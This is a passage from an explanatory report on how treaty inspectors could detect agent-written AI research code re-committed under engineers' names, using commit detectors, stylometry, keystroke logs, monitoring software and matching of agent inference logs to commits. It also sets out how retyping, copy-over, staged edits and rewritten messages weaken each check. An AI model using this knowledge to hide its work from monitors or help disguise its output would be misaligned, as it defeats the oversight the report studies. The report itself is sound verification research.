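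AgenTag's 0.89 looks better than a precision of 0.332 mainly because AgenTag was tested on samples in which half the pull requests came from agents. If its mistakes are split evenly, it gets 89% of agent work and 89% of human work right. Among 10,000 items, of which 590 (5.9%) came from agents, it would then catch 525 of the 590 and wrongly flag about 1,035 human items. That is a precision of 34%, almost exactly what Horikawa and colleagues measured. The two studies' findings on how good detectors are therefore differ much less than 0.89 and 0.332 make it seem.

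A summary score can mislead even on realistic samples. Horikawa and colleagues report a weighted F1 of 0.919 for their TF-IDF detector. This measure averages the scores for agent and human commits, weighted by the number of each. A detector that labeled every commit human would score about 0.912 on the same test while identifying no agent commits.

AgenTag also contains the closest thing to a field test. Ghaleb had the model score pull requests from human accounts with any agent identifiers hidden. Those that had contained explicit identifiers were 5.0% of the whole set but 39.1% of the pull requests the model rated more than 90% likely to be agent work. The model can therefore detect real agent work submitted under people's names. However, these developers had kept the agent's description, and 30 of the 40 highest-scoring pull requests used the structured templates typical of agents. A laboratory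 engineer who wrote her own description would remove this clue as well.

### Agents the detector has not seen

A frontier laboratory may well use unreleased agents, so an inspector's detector could be run on code from an agent absent from its training data. Horikawa and colleagues simulated this by leaving one agent at a time out of training. XGBoost's AUC fell to 0.702 for an unseen Claude Code and 0.706 for an unseen Copilot. The TF-IDF detector, which was the better of the two on familiar agents, fell to 0.524 for Claude Code. It had apparently learned the vocabulary of particular tools, most of which did not help it recognise a new one.

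The cut-off transferred even less well. With a cut-off chosen on the other four agents, XGBoost caught 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Detection worked better when Cursor, Devin or Google Jules was the unseen agent, with AUCs around 0.9, but there were far fewer of their commits to test on, and the training data included many of Claude Code's long messages.

Inspectors of a declared laboratory could require it to run its agents on sample tasks and hand over the results, which researchers who study public code cannot do. AgenTag gives some idea of how much these samples would help. Ten labelled pull requests were enough to add a new agent to those its model could identify, but the model's F1 for the new agent averaged only 0.551. A laboratory could supply thousands of examples rather than ten, but the inspectors would have to trust that the agent in the demonstration was configured like the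 one doing the research.

A detector would also need regular retraining. Horikawa and colleagues trained an XGBoost detector on commits from June 2025 and did not update it. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. During the dip, fewer Copilot commits contained the template text that its pull requests usually leave behind, which may explain it. The detector's AUC for Claude Code held up better, but at the original cut-off it never caught more than 9.1% of Claude Code commits in any later month. For the TF-IDF detector, retraining on data up to July raised the AUC for Claude Code on August 2026 commits from 0.631 to 0.801.

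### Does the code match the named person's earlier work?

All the detectors described so far test whether a commit looks like an agent's. An inspector could instead test whether it looks like Okafor's. This is authorship verification, which Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis (2026), in *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry*, distinguish from authorship attribution. Attribution picks the most likely author from a list, whereas verification tests one claimed author and doesn't need to identify who wrote the code if the claim is false. This is an advantage in detecting re-committed code, because the inspector wouldn't need examples from the laboratory's secret agent.

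Identifying programmers by their coding style predates coding agents. Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, studied C++ programs from Google Code Jam, an annual programming contest. They measured word choice, layout and the abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how the statements in a program nest inside one another. Their classifier picked the right author from 1,600 programmers with 94% accuracy, using only about eight earlier files from each person, averaging 70 lines. More skilled programmers were easier to recognise, and so was code for harder problems, so the method may work well on research engineers.

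Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also described how to verify who wrote disputed code. A classifier is trained on the person's earlier code and on code by unrelated programmers, then used to predict which group the disputed code belongs to. In their example, which resembles re-committing, a Verizon investigation had found that an employee of an American company was sending her work to programmers in China. They suggested that a comparison with her original code could have shown whether she wrote the recent work, but they did not study the case.

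The method will probably work less well in a laboratory than in programming contests. Contestants work alone, choose their own style and solve the same problems, so most of the differences between their programs come from the people. In a company, colleagues edit each other's files, and automatic formatters remove many personal habits. *Authorship Attribution of Source Code* (2020) tested attribution on the history of IntelliJ IDEA, a large Java project, and got very different results from those on the usual datasets when it accounted for what each programmer had been working on. A survey of 47 studies from 2012 to 2025 by Horváth and colleagues finds that most concern attribution among a fixed set of candidates, often using the same few datasets. Verification has had much less attention.

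Newer models have not removed these limits. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven language models to recognise 463 developers from about 12,000 pieces of code. The models beat an older neural network, but they had trouble when different people solved a problem in the same idiom, and pieces shorter than 200 tokens (perhaps twenty lines) contained too little style to identify who wrote them. Accuracy on solutions to practice problems was 64% in C++ and 94% in C#. The paper attributes the difference to C++ programmers writing more alike. That may be part of the reason, but the C# set had four authors and the C++ set had 142, which made the C# task much easier.

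Many commits in a training codebase are shorter than twenty lines. Okafor's 300-line method is long enough to compare with her earlier code, but she may never have written this kind of research code before, so a mismatch might only reflect the new kind of work.

No known study has tested whether programmers who routinely use AI tools still match their own earlier code. The closest evidence comes from *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), in which participants who had used ChatGPT considered an average of 44.6% of their submitted code to be their own, compared with 80.8% among those who had worked without AI and could use Google. These figures measure feelings of ownership, and people can feel little ownership of code that is recognisably in their style. Still, the result suggests that ChatGPT or an agent could have contributed half of "Okafor's earlier code". If an inspector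 used that code as the standard, new agent code might match it well because the earlier code was also partly AI-written, and the inspector would wrongly take the match as evidence that Okafor wrote the new code herself.

### Why older code makes a poor baseline

Using only code from before coding agents would make the author lines more reliable, but programmers' habits have changed since then. *Authorship Attribution of Source Code* found that the habits of IntelliJ's programmers shifted over time, even before coding agents existed, and that this made them harder to identify.

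Horikawa and colleagues found a similar shift across 1,224 repositories with human commits in all three of their periods. People's commit messages were already getting longer between 2020–21 and 2023–24, but the code changed mostly afterwards, once agents had arrived. For the number of changed lines per file, they report a correlation of 0.030 between the first two periods and 0.738 between the last two. On this scale, 0 means about as many repositories decreased as increased, and 1 means all increased. The correlation measures how consistent the change was, not how large. The change seems to have been modest, with the median human commit going from 16 changed lines to 21 and the median message from 8 words to 9.

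There are at least two possible explanations. People may have picked up agents' habits, or started taking on bigger changes because a tool helps with the tedious parts. Or some of the newer "human" commits may be unlabeled agent work. Both may be true, and the figures aren't enough to tell them apart.

An old baseline makes a detector look better than it is. XGBoost's AUC was 0.841 when Horikawa and colleagues trained it against human commits from 2023–24, and 0.792 with human commits from the same months as the agents'. In the first case, it had partly learned the difference between 2024 and 2026 commits. In an inspection, that error would put honest engineers under suspicion. If Okafor's only trusted code dates from 2021, her real work from 2026 may not look like hers, because she has five more years of experience, works in a different framework and now writes longer commit messages, as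 most people do.

An inspector therefore has to choose between recent samples that agents may have contaminated and old ones that no longer represent the person. The best solution is probably to have engineers write new code samples under observation when the agreement takes effect and periodically afterward. Doing this for a few hundred researchers would require few resources, but people write differently when someone is watching and the task is small.

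### What is left after retyping, copy-over and staged edits

Nobody has run these detectors on code that people deliberately re-committed, so any comparison of the three forms has to be inferred from the studies above. In all three, the person's message replaces the agent's, which removes the strongest evidence. An agent's involvement can also show in the branch name or a pull request label. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) mentions branches whose names begin with "codex/". Work that arrives in a new branch under a person's account will usually lack these signs too.

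Copy-over leaves the most evidence for an inspector. It keeps the agent's comments and usually the size of the whole change. Ghaleb found that comments were denser in Claude Code's work than in other agents'. According to the size-matched results, though, even unaltered agent code gives a detector very little evidence of its origin. The exact text would be more useful if the inspector obtained the agent's original output to compare it with.

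A person who retypes an agent's code may shorten a comment, rename a variable or space the lines as she usually does, but she mostly keeps the structure, which matters a lot in stylometry. Of the 928 features that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found most informative, 44% came from the syntax tree and only 1% from layout. Retyped code could therefore fail to match the named person's usual structure even if its surface looks like hers. But it might also be an ambiguous blend of the two styles, which would be hard to distinguish from the honest case in which she rewrote part of an agent's draft.

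Staged edits mainly weaken the evidence from size. A 300-line change split into fifteen commits looks ordinary at each step, and many of the commits are too short to show much style. Horikawa and colleagues scored each commit separately, so a tool built like theirs would be at its weakest here. An inspector can recover the code's full length and total size by examining the branch as one change, much as AgenTag treats a pull request, but this does not recover the agent's message.

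People and agents can also imitate a style, so code that looks like Okafor's is weak evidence that she wrote it. A mismatch is somewhat more informative, but given the error rates, it can justify little more than asking her about the code and checking records from outside the repository.

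## What typing and editing records show

A commit contains only the version of the code that its author chose to save. Software on Maria Okafor's computer can record what she typed, deleted and pasted to produce that version, and in what order. People who compose a text usually leave a different record from people who copy one, so such a log might show that she copied existing code.

### What the logs contain

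A keystroke log has a row for every key press and mouse click. *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) studied essay writing with a program that records when each key was pressed and released, where the cursor was, how long the writer had paused, and what changed in the text. Software can use these rows to rebuild the document as it stood at any moment.

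Editor logs are usually less detailed. Some record each paste, deletion and accepted suggestion, while others save a snapshot of the file at intervals. If 100 characters appear between two snapshots taken 30 seconds apart, Okafor could have typed or pasted them, but she couldn't have typed 1,500 in that time.

Crossley and colleagues explain the difference between composing and copying with a standard psychological model of writing. In this model, a writer thinks of an idea, puts it into words, types them, and then evaluates and revises them. Someone who is copying mostly types. People who are composing therefore tend to pause for a long time before new sentences, delete often, and jump back to earlier passages. People who are copying work from start to finish, and more of their pauses come in the middle or at the end of words, probably because they can remember only a little of the source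 at a time.

### A ten-line function, written and copied

Suppose Okafor needs a function that sets the learning rate during training. The rate should rise during a warm-up period and then fall along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak.

```python
def lr_at(step, peak, warmup, total):
    if total <= warmup:
        raise ValueError("total must exceed warmup")
    if step < warmup:
        return peak * (step + 1) / warmup
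    done = (step - warmup) / (total - warmup)
    done = min(done, 1.0)
    floor = 0.1 * peak
    cosine = 0.5 * (1 + math.cos(math.pi * done))
    return floor + (peak - floor) * cosine
```

If she composes it, she might start with the curve, typing line 1 without `warmup`, a simpler line 6, and then lines 9 and 10. She jumps to the top of the file to import the `math` library and runs the code. Next she adds the warm-up in lines 4 and 5 and goes back to change lines 1 and 6. When she tests it beyond the last training step, the learning rate starts to rise again, so she adds line 7. She decides the rate shouldn't fall to zero, so she adds line 8 and rewrites line 10. Finally, a test in which the warm-up lasts the whole run fails with a division by zero, so she adds the check in lines 2 and 3.

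If she copies the function from an agent's output, she will probably type it from top to bottom. Line 1 will have all four arguments from the start, and the check in lines 2 and 3 will appear before the division that makes it necessary.

| | Composing | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which the lines appear | 1, 6, 9, 10, 4, 5, 7, 8, 2, 3 | 1 to 10 |
| Earlier lines she goes back to change | 1, 6 and 10 | None, apart from typing errors |
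| Characters typed | About 450 | About 375 |
| Final length (about 360 characters) as a share of characters typed | 80% | 96% |

The counts of typed characters are invented, and real logs are less tidy. An engineer who has written this function several times might type the check first and make no mistakes, producing a log much like the one on the right.

### Essays copied word for word

In the best-known result in this field, Crossley and colleagues distinguished composed essays from copied ones with 99% accuracy. They paid online workers to write an argumentative essay in 30 minutes, collecting 4,992 essays before ChatGPT was released. They chose 500 of the better ones and paid other workers to retype them word for word from the screen. They then trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to tell the two groups apart using 65 measurements of the typing.

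| Average per essay | Written | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause (gaps above 0.2 seconds) | 1.65 s | 0.75 s |
| Pause before a sentence | 12.7 s | 3.9 s |
| Insertions into earlier text | 33 | 4 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Pauses within words | 409 | 765 |
| Final text as a share of text typed | 82% | 95% |

The classifier got three of 300 test essays wrong, but the paper is inconsistent about how many of the three were original essays misjudged as copied. Its table of errors lists one, while its later discussion describes two. Two is more likely because it fits a test set with 150 essays of each kind, and it would make the false accusation rate 1.3%. One of those two writers had made no insertions and the other only three. Crossley and colleagues suggest that they may have used an early language model or may have planned well before typing.

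The 99% comes from an easy version of the problem. The copyists had instructions to reproduce the text exactly, whereas an engineer retyping an agent's code may fix a bug along the way. The essays also averaged 365 words, which gives a classifier much more typing to analyze than a ten-line function does. Crossley and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which accuracy was only 78% on texts of about 650 characters, nearly twice the length of Okafor's function.

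Other studies report weaker results. In *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs*, Kundu, Mehta and colleagues (2024) had 40 students answer questions once on their own and once with ChatGPT and the internet, and added two older collections of free and copied typing. Their detector was 75% to 86% accurate when the training and test conditions matched, but 52% to 81% when they didn't, and the bottom of that range is close to guessing. An inspector would usually face mismatched conditions, since nobody has a collection of typing logs from engineers caught retyping agent code.

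Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, measured whether people pause longer before harder passages. The correlation between difficulty and pause length was 0.35 to 0.55 in composed text and below 0.15 in copied text, though the two ranges come from different datasets. A classifier using seven typing features reached a ROC AUC of 0.83 on essays by 4,971 writers. Condrey works for the company Writerslogic, so the result needs independent confirmation. Nobody seems to have tried the measure on programmers, but in principle it suits code well because it compares each person's hard passages with their own easy ones, so slow typists are not at a disadvantage.

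### The September 2026 study of pasted code

The research closest to re-committing is by Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, who describe it as the first analysis of when and how AI-written material arrives in programming records. They used three existing collections:

- 1,447 writing sessions in which 63 people composed stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model
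- editor records of 243 programmers doing short tasks with an AI assistant, with a snapshot every 15 to 45 seconds
- 5.1 million keystrokes by 487 students in a 2019 programming course, before such assistants existed

Code from an AI assistant arrived in much larger pieces. Among 45 programmers whose records allowed a direct comparison, snapshot intervals that included AI code added 188 characters on average, compared with 51 for intervals without it. In the 2019 course, the typical burst of typing was six characters long, and 0.2% of the records contained a single insertion of more than 100 characters.

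Davalos and Zhang then asked whether a classifier could recognise wholesale delegation, where a person pastes in AI output and edits it lightly. No public dataset contained this behaviour, so they simulated it. Each of their 150 artificial programming records has one or two large insertions near the start, followed by small edits whose size and timing come from real programmers. The classifier had to separate these from 88 real records with no AI use and 131 in which people worked with an AI assistant.

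| Programming record | F1 | Share of all inserted code in the largest insertion | Deletion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use | 0.590 | 8% | 0.19 |
| Working with an assistant | 0.701 | 8% | 0.49 |
| Simulated delegation | 0.997 | 82% | 0.04 |

The classifier mislabeled one of the 219 real records (0.46%) as delegation. It often confused the other two groups with each other, which Davalos and Zhang consider acceptable because they are concerned with students who are allowed to use AI but not to hand over the whole assignment. A restriction on agents might likewise ban only full delegation and allow autocompletion. If it also banned lighter forms of assistance, these records would be little help in enforcing it.

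The 0.997 partly reflects how the researchers defined delegation. They defined it as a large early insertion, and the classifier then found large early insertions. They acknowledge this and say the result shows what can be detected in the logs, not how accurate the method would be in real use. When they removed the most informative measurement, the F1 for delegation in programming fell only to 0.977, but the simulated records were still generated by the same procedure.

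The false positive rate is also uncertain. It rests on one error in 219, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%. If 300 engineers each produced five records a week, a rate of 0.46% would mean about seven false flags a week, and 2.5% would mean about 38. Davalos and Zhang list several innocent reasons a record might be flagged, such as drafting in another editor, dictating, resuming work done offline, or pasting in a template.

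The main limitation for re-committing is that the study simulated pasting, so its results provide some evidence about copying over but no direct evidence about retyping. The strong results on retyping come from essays.

The study also gives a reason to test the essay findings on code before applying them to it. In the essay experiment, heavy deletion was a sign of original work. But programmers who used an assistant deleted far more than those who did not, because they discarded or reworked most of what it gave them. Only 13.7% of the autocomplete suggestions they accepted survived intact. An inspector who took frequent deletions as a sign of unaided work could misjudge many of these programmers.

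### Students who typed in a straight line

Programming courses provide a little evidence about retyped code. In *PasteTrace*, McDonald, Robertson and Peruma (2025) modified a simple code editor to log every edit and trace where pasted code came from. They tried it in two introductory courses at the University of Hawaiʻi and received six submissions from one and 18 from the other. Students had explicit permission to plagiarise, and the researchers had put complete solutions online for them to find.

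One submission in the second course contained no large pastes from outside, but when the researchers replayed the edits as an animation, the code appeared in order from start to finish, as if the student had been copying it out. The student said they had followed a video of somebody programming the same fractal. This seems to be a real case of retyped code being detected, but it is only one case, and a person noticed it by watching the replay.

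These logs can be ambiguous, as other submissions show. One student pasted in a large section from another project on the same computer, then spent around eight hours over about a week debugging and improving it. McDonald and colleagues judged this legitimate. Another student did much the same and blamed a fault in the editor. This erased the history of how the code had been typed. In a third case, the researchers could not decide whether the work was the student's own.

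Keystroke logs may also discourage copying before anybody analyses them. *Plagiarism Deterrence in CS1 Through Keystroke Data* (Hart, Mano and colleagues, 2023) found that students in two terms of a first university programming course were less likely to plagiarise when they had to hand in their keystrokes with their code. This might not carry over to a laboratory, where an engineer who re-commits code may be following instructions from the people who would otherwise discipline her.

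### Professional programmers

The programmers in these studies mostly did small, self-contained tasks. Research engineers more often change a few lines in a very large codebase, and spend much of the day reading code and waiting for experiments. Changing four lines involves too little typing to show whether somebody wrote them or copied them.

Engineers also add large blocks of code for ordinary reasons. They move functions between files, switch branches (which can replace the contents of many files at once) and use tools that rename a variable everywhere it occurs. PasteTrace treats any paste of more than three lines from outside the editor as possible plagiarism. That threshold is reasonable for beginners but would flag most professionals daily. If the restriction covered only some research, engineers could also legally accept thousands of lines of agent code for a product on the same day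 they were forbidden to accept any for a training method.

Typing code straight through has innocent explanations too. Okafor may be implementing an algorithm from a published paper, entering a design she worked out on a whiteboard, or rewriting something she lost. At most, the log shows that the code, or a detailed plan for it, existed before she typed it, not that an agent produced it.

The logs would be most useful for long, new pieces of restricted code, such as her 300-line training method. Suppose she entered all 300 lines in order in one afternoon with hardly a correction, although she wrote her other research code from the same months in irregular bursts. The inspector would then have a good reason to ask what she was working from. Comparing the session with her own other work avoids penalising people who simply type neatly. Davalos and Zhang also compare AI insertions with each author's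 own typing.

Inspectors could also check the logs against the repository. Each new line in a commit should match some event on a monitored computer, such as typing, a paste or the output of a tool. If 300 lines match nothing, the laboratory has to explain how they got there. This check doesn't require a classifier. Honest laboratories will also have gaps in their logs, because logging software crashes and people work on unmonitored machines.

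The table is a rough judgement of what each record could expose. The experiments on code mainly support the copy-over column. Davalos and Zhang simulated pasting, while McDonald and colleagues recorded real pastes by students, including one of 75 lines from ChatGPT. The only evidence from code on retyping is the student who followed a video.

| Record | Retyping | Copy-over | Staged edits |
|---|---|---|---|
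| Keystroke log | Possibly, from the order of typing, the pauses and the lack of revision | Yes, because the code arrives without being typed | Possibly, if finished code arrives in pieces with little revision |
| Log of pastes and edits | Weakly, from the order of construction | Yes, as a large paste or a file from elsewhere | Possibly, from repeated pastes |
| Snapshots every 15 to 45 seconds | Weakly | Yes, as a sudden jump in length | Uncertain |
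| Commit history | No | Sometimes, as one unusually large commit | Rarely |

Even a "yes" here means only that the record could show how the code was entered, and the inspector would still need other evidence that it came from an agent. Davalos and Zhang acknowledge that typing evidence can be defeated, so a log that looks like ordinary composition does not rule out agent-written code.

### Monitoring software and controlled workplaces

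Unlike commits, which any software project has, typing logs exist only if somebody decides to collect them. Scher proposes requiring monitoring software on the work devices of high-risk organisations and researchers, with inspectors overseeing it. The idea ranks third among the twelve mechanisms for declared organisations. Many companies and government agencies already run similar programs, for example to prevent leaks of confidential files or detect intrusions. Unlike those programs, Scher's would give outside inspectors, possibly from a rival state, access to the results.

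Scher's proposal does not specify what the software would collect, which matters a great deal for detecting re-committed code. Software designed to detect leaked files may record which documents an engineer opened but not the order in which she typed the parts of a function. An agreement would have to specify the code editor, the repositories covered, and how precisely the software records time.

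Monitoring work computers at a few declared laboratories would be manageable, and a much smaller task than following everyone with relevant skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

The last of the twelve is controlled workplaces, where researchers would work in secured rooms without personal devices, like those governments use for classified material, on computers running the monitoring software. Inspectors could also use network activity and door-badge records, which companies already examine to catch employees secretly working a second job. Scher suggests controlled workplaces for cases where states fear that monitoring alone won't be enough.

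Such a room would make it harder for Okafor to copy from an unmonitored screen. But most workplace security protects an employer from its staff, and when agent-written code is re-committed, the employer may be the one breaking the rule. If the laboratory runs the room, the computers and the logging software, the inspectors are relying on records kept by the organisation they suspect. They would need to control the software themselves, or at least have a reliable way to detect changes to it.

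### Do most AI companies already record keystrokes?

In arguing for whole-lab inspection, AI Frontiers claims that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help with automation, but the public evidence falls well short of showing this.

Meta, the documented example, announced a programme to collect this data in April 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). According to iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, the programme covered staff in the United States and recorded their typing, clicks and mouse movements in work-related applications and websites, with occasional screenshots. Meta wanted examples of how people use computers, such as choosing from menus, to train its agents to do the same.

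It is not clear whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the Chinese developers do anything similar. Companies have little reason to publicise it, so their silence doesn't refute the claim that most do, but evidence from one company doesn't establish it. General workplace surveillance doesn't settle the question either. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes employers who track workers' locations, phone calls and keystrokes, but an inspector couldn't tell from a count of keystrokes per hour whether an engineer was composing or copying.

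Even Meta's records would have had gaps. More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the programme, citing privacy, data security and drained laptop batteries, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions. Engadget's *Meta will reportedly let employees take 30-minute breaks from its tracking program* reports that the exemptions were limited to a few groups, including people who handle sensitive material. At an AI laboratory, those people could include the researchers inspectors most want to monitor.

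In June, Meta paused the programme after employees' data became visible across the company, as TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) reports. Meta had promised to use the data only for training models, so giving it to inspectors would break that promise unless the company or the law changed the terms first.

### Privacy

A full keystroke log can contain passwords, private messages, and deleted sentences. The timing data is sensitive even without the text, because typing rhythm can identify a person. Condrey notes that stress, fatigue, motor impairments, and writing in a second language affect this rhythm. A monitoring system could therefore reveal an engineer's health to her employer or to a foreign government, and the same factors could make an innocent person's typing look suspicious. Scher warns more broadly that governments could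 misuse verification measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

One safeguard is to collect less. The program in the essay study logged only what people typed into the study's own web pages, and a laboratory's software could record only activity in the code editor on projects that the restriction covers. Scher suggests automated analysis, so that inspectors would see possible violations rather than the raw logs. This would also protect trade secrets, since a log detailed enough to rebuild every version of a file contains all of the laboratory's code.

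Another way to protect privacy is to blur the timing. Condrey proposes rounding each interval between keystrokes down to a multiple of five milliseconds. This changes a one-second pause by less than 0.5% but can change a 100-millisecond gap by up to 5%, so it should remove more information about who is typing than about planning. Condrey's estimate of the privacy gain comes from a model, not a test.

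Davalos and Zhang go further, measuring programming only by the amount of text added or deleted between snapshots up to 45 seconds apart, with no record of the text itself. Employees would accept this much more easily, and it should be enough to reveal a large paste. It would not be enough to detect retyping, which shows in short pauses and in the order in which the lines appear. As a laboratory records less to protect its engineers' privacy, its logs therefore become less useful for detecting anything except copy-over.

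They also set four conditions for using such logs on students. Students should know in advance what the software records and see the same timeline as whoever judges them. A flag should lead to a conversation, not decide the case. Somebody should also measure the system's false positives for different groups, such as first- and second-language writers, before anybody relies on it.

All four would be sensible in a laboratory, but the second is awkward between rival states because a laboratory that sees every flagged timeline will gradually learn what triggers the inspectors' software, which inspectors may want to keep secret. But an engineer who could face criminal penalties needs to see the evidence, and she may be the only person who can explain that she spent the previous week working out the method on paper.

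## What the agent's own run leaves behind

A keystroke log starts when the code reaches Maria Okafor's computer, after the agent has done its work on other machines. Records of the agent's run can show where the code came from even though the commit is in her name, provided that somebody kept those records and inspectors have reason to trust them.

### From prompt to merge

In the earlier example of the 300-line training method, Okafor's manager asks an agent on Friday evening to find a cheaper way to train a model. The agent reads the codebase, writes sixty variants over the weekend and trains a small model with each. On Monday it reports the best one and saves it on its own branch. Okafor copies the code to a new branch, and on Thursday her team merges it under her name.

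| Step | Record | Where the record usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request and the agent's replies | Inference log, with times | Servers that run the model |
| Reading files, editing them and running commands | Transcript of tool calls (the agent's actions outside its own text) | Machine that runs the agent |
| Checking that the code works | Test results | Testing system |
| Training sixty small models | Job submissions, settings and results | Job scheduler and experiment tracker |
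| All the computing above | Chip-hours and power draw | Data centre |
| Saving the agent's branch | Upload record, and perhaps the abandoned branch itself | Repository host |
| Thursday's merge | Commit in Okafor's name | Repository |

Only the last row changes when Okafor puts her name on the code. Several of the other records would exist even without an agreement, because AI companies constantly save experiment and job logs to track compute and archive their research, according to AI Frontiers.

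Public data gives some idea of how much a run leaves behind. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had installed a logging tool. The logs contain prompts, replies, tool calls, token counts (tokens are the chunks of text a model processes) and, for some agents, the transcripts of other agents that the first one started. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined an earlier set of these sessions with timestamped chat histories that developers had exported to their repositories, for a total of 20,574 sessions.

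In sessions where agents wrote nearly all the committed code, the median use was 2.7 million tokens per 100 committed lines, including text that the model reread. At that rate, Okafor's 300 lines would correspond to about 8 million tokens, not counting any experiments. Only 65.0% of the lines that agents wrote in these sessions reached a commit, so the log would also contain about 160 lines of false starts that copy-over leaves out of the repository. These figures come from open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions, and figures from a laboratory could be quite different.

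### Matching logged output to commits

An inspector with the inference log and the repository can look for code that appears in both. Companies that sell coding agents already do this for their customers. When a team merges a pull request, Anthropic's analytics software finds Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after. It then compares the added lines with the code from those sessions, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters. It also ignores which branch the code came from, so moving the code to a new branch wouldn't by itself prevent a match.

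The software is for customers who want to know how much Claude Code contributes. It is designed to undercount, so it doesn't credit Claude Code with code that developers have changed by more than 20%. An inspector would probably want a looser standard, with a person reviewing the partial matches. The software is also unavailable to organisations that have arranged for Anthropic not to retain their data, so an agreement would have to require laboratories to keep their agents' output.

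Baumann and colleagues traced the code in more detail by replaying each recorded edit in order, labelling every line as the agent's or older code, and checking which of the agent's lines survived into the commit. This method misses lines that a person has reworked, so they examined 100 deletions of agent code by hand to see how often that happened. In 92 cases the code was really gone, in four it had reappeared with few changes, and in four the committed code was somewhat similar. Line matching therefore seems to miss little in ordinary work, but these developers had no reason to hide anything.

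### How well a match survives editing

Finding reworked code is the job of code-clone detection, which looks for pieces of code that are identical or similar. Researchers distinguish four kinds of clone:

| Kind | How the two pieces differ |
|---|---|
| Exact | Only in comments, spacing and layout |
| Renamed | Also in names, data types or fixed values |
| Near-miss | Also in some added, removed or changed statements |
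| Semantic | In structure, although they do the same thing |

A standard method for the closer kinds is Winnowing, which Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, describe and build on. It removes comments and spaces, cuts the remaining text into overlapping pieces of five characters, and turns each piece into a number. From every four consecutive numbers it keeps the smallest as a fingerprint. Any run of at least eight characters that two files share will then give them at least one fingerprint in common. Their similarity is

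similarity = fingerprints in both files / fingerprints in either file

If the agent's file has 60 distinct fingerprints, Okafor's has 50, and 40 are in both, the similarity is 40 / 70, or 57%.

Comparing a commit with every stored output in this way is slow. Gurioli and colleagues first use a neural network to pick the 100 most similar candidates, then rank those with Winnowing. In a test with 100,000 pieces of code and some variables randomly renamed, their method did about as well as Winnowing alone on fragments of 30 tokens and up to 5.4% better on fragments of 60 or more. They designed it to trace model output to training data, but an inspector could use the same two steps to trace commits to an agent's output.

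They did not attempt near-miss or semantic clones, because code changed that much could come from one source or generalise from many. Other researchers do try to detect semantic clones, but their results are fragile. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, tested 14 detectors on three datasets. Of 25 detector-dataset pairs that began with an F1 above 90%, 21 lost at least ten percentage points after the researchers rewrote the code without changing what it did. An inspector who finds no match therefore can't conclude that a person wrote the code.

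An inspector could also run both pieces of code on the same inputs. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a single difference in output proves the two are not equivalent, but that agreement on every tested input leaves their behaviour on other inputs unknown. Even if the outputs always matched, the inspector could conclude only that Okafor and the agent implemented the same method, which two people working from the same paper would also do.

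### Monday's output and Thursday's commit

Suppose the agent's log for Monday contains this function, which gives each layer of a model its own learning rate:

```python
def layer_rates(base, norms, floor=0.1):
    mean = sum(norms) / len(norms)
    scales = [mean / max(n, 1e-8) for n in norms]
    scales = [max(s, floor) for s in scales]
    return [base * s for s in scales]
```

Okafor's commit on Thursday contains this one:

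```python
def per_layer_lr(lr, grad_norms, floor=0.1):
    avg = sum(grad_norms) / len(grad_norms)
    ratios = [avg / max(g, 1e-8) for g in grad_norms]
    ratios = [max(r, floor) for r in ratios]
    return [lr * r for r in ratios]
```

No line is the same in both, but the two are renamed clones. All five lines match once a program replaces the chosen names with placeholders in order of appearance.

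Five matching lines are weak evidence because many programmers would write this function similarly. The value `1e-8` adds almost no evidence, since it is a common guard against dividing by zero. The floor of 0.1 is more informative because Okafor could as easily have chosen 0.05 or 0.2. If the log shows that the agent tried all three on Sunday and settled on 0.1, and no record shows Okafor testing the value, she probably got it from the agent. A 300-line method contains many choices like this, and it would be hard to explain matches on all of them as coincidence.

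The inspector also has to allow for chance matches in a large search. Suppose a month of logs holds 200,000 short functions and the engineers commit 5,000, which makes a billion pairs to compare. If one unrelated pair in ten million matches by chance, the search produces 100 false matches. Requiring longer matches and comparing only related files from nearby dates would remove most of them.

### Matches with an innocent explanation

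A genuine match shows only that the same code appeared in a model's output and in a commit. Okafor may have written the function the previous Friday, then pasted it into a permitted assistant to look for a bug, and the assistant may have repeated it in its reply. If so, the log should show her version in the prompt before it appears in any output. Or both versions may come from an older file in the repository.

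The agreement may also allow some kinds of AI assistance. Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API* attributes the lines of each commit to Cursor's autocompletion, its agent or non-AI input. A record like this would have helped in the open-tv dispute, where the contributor said they had used only autocompletion. An inspector would still need to know that the tool recorded all of the contributor's work.

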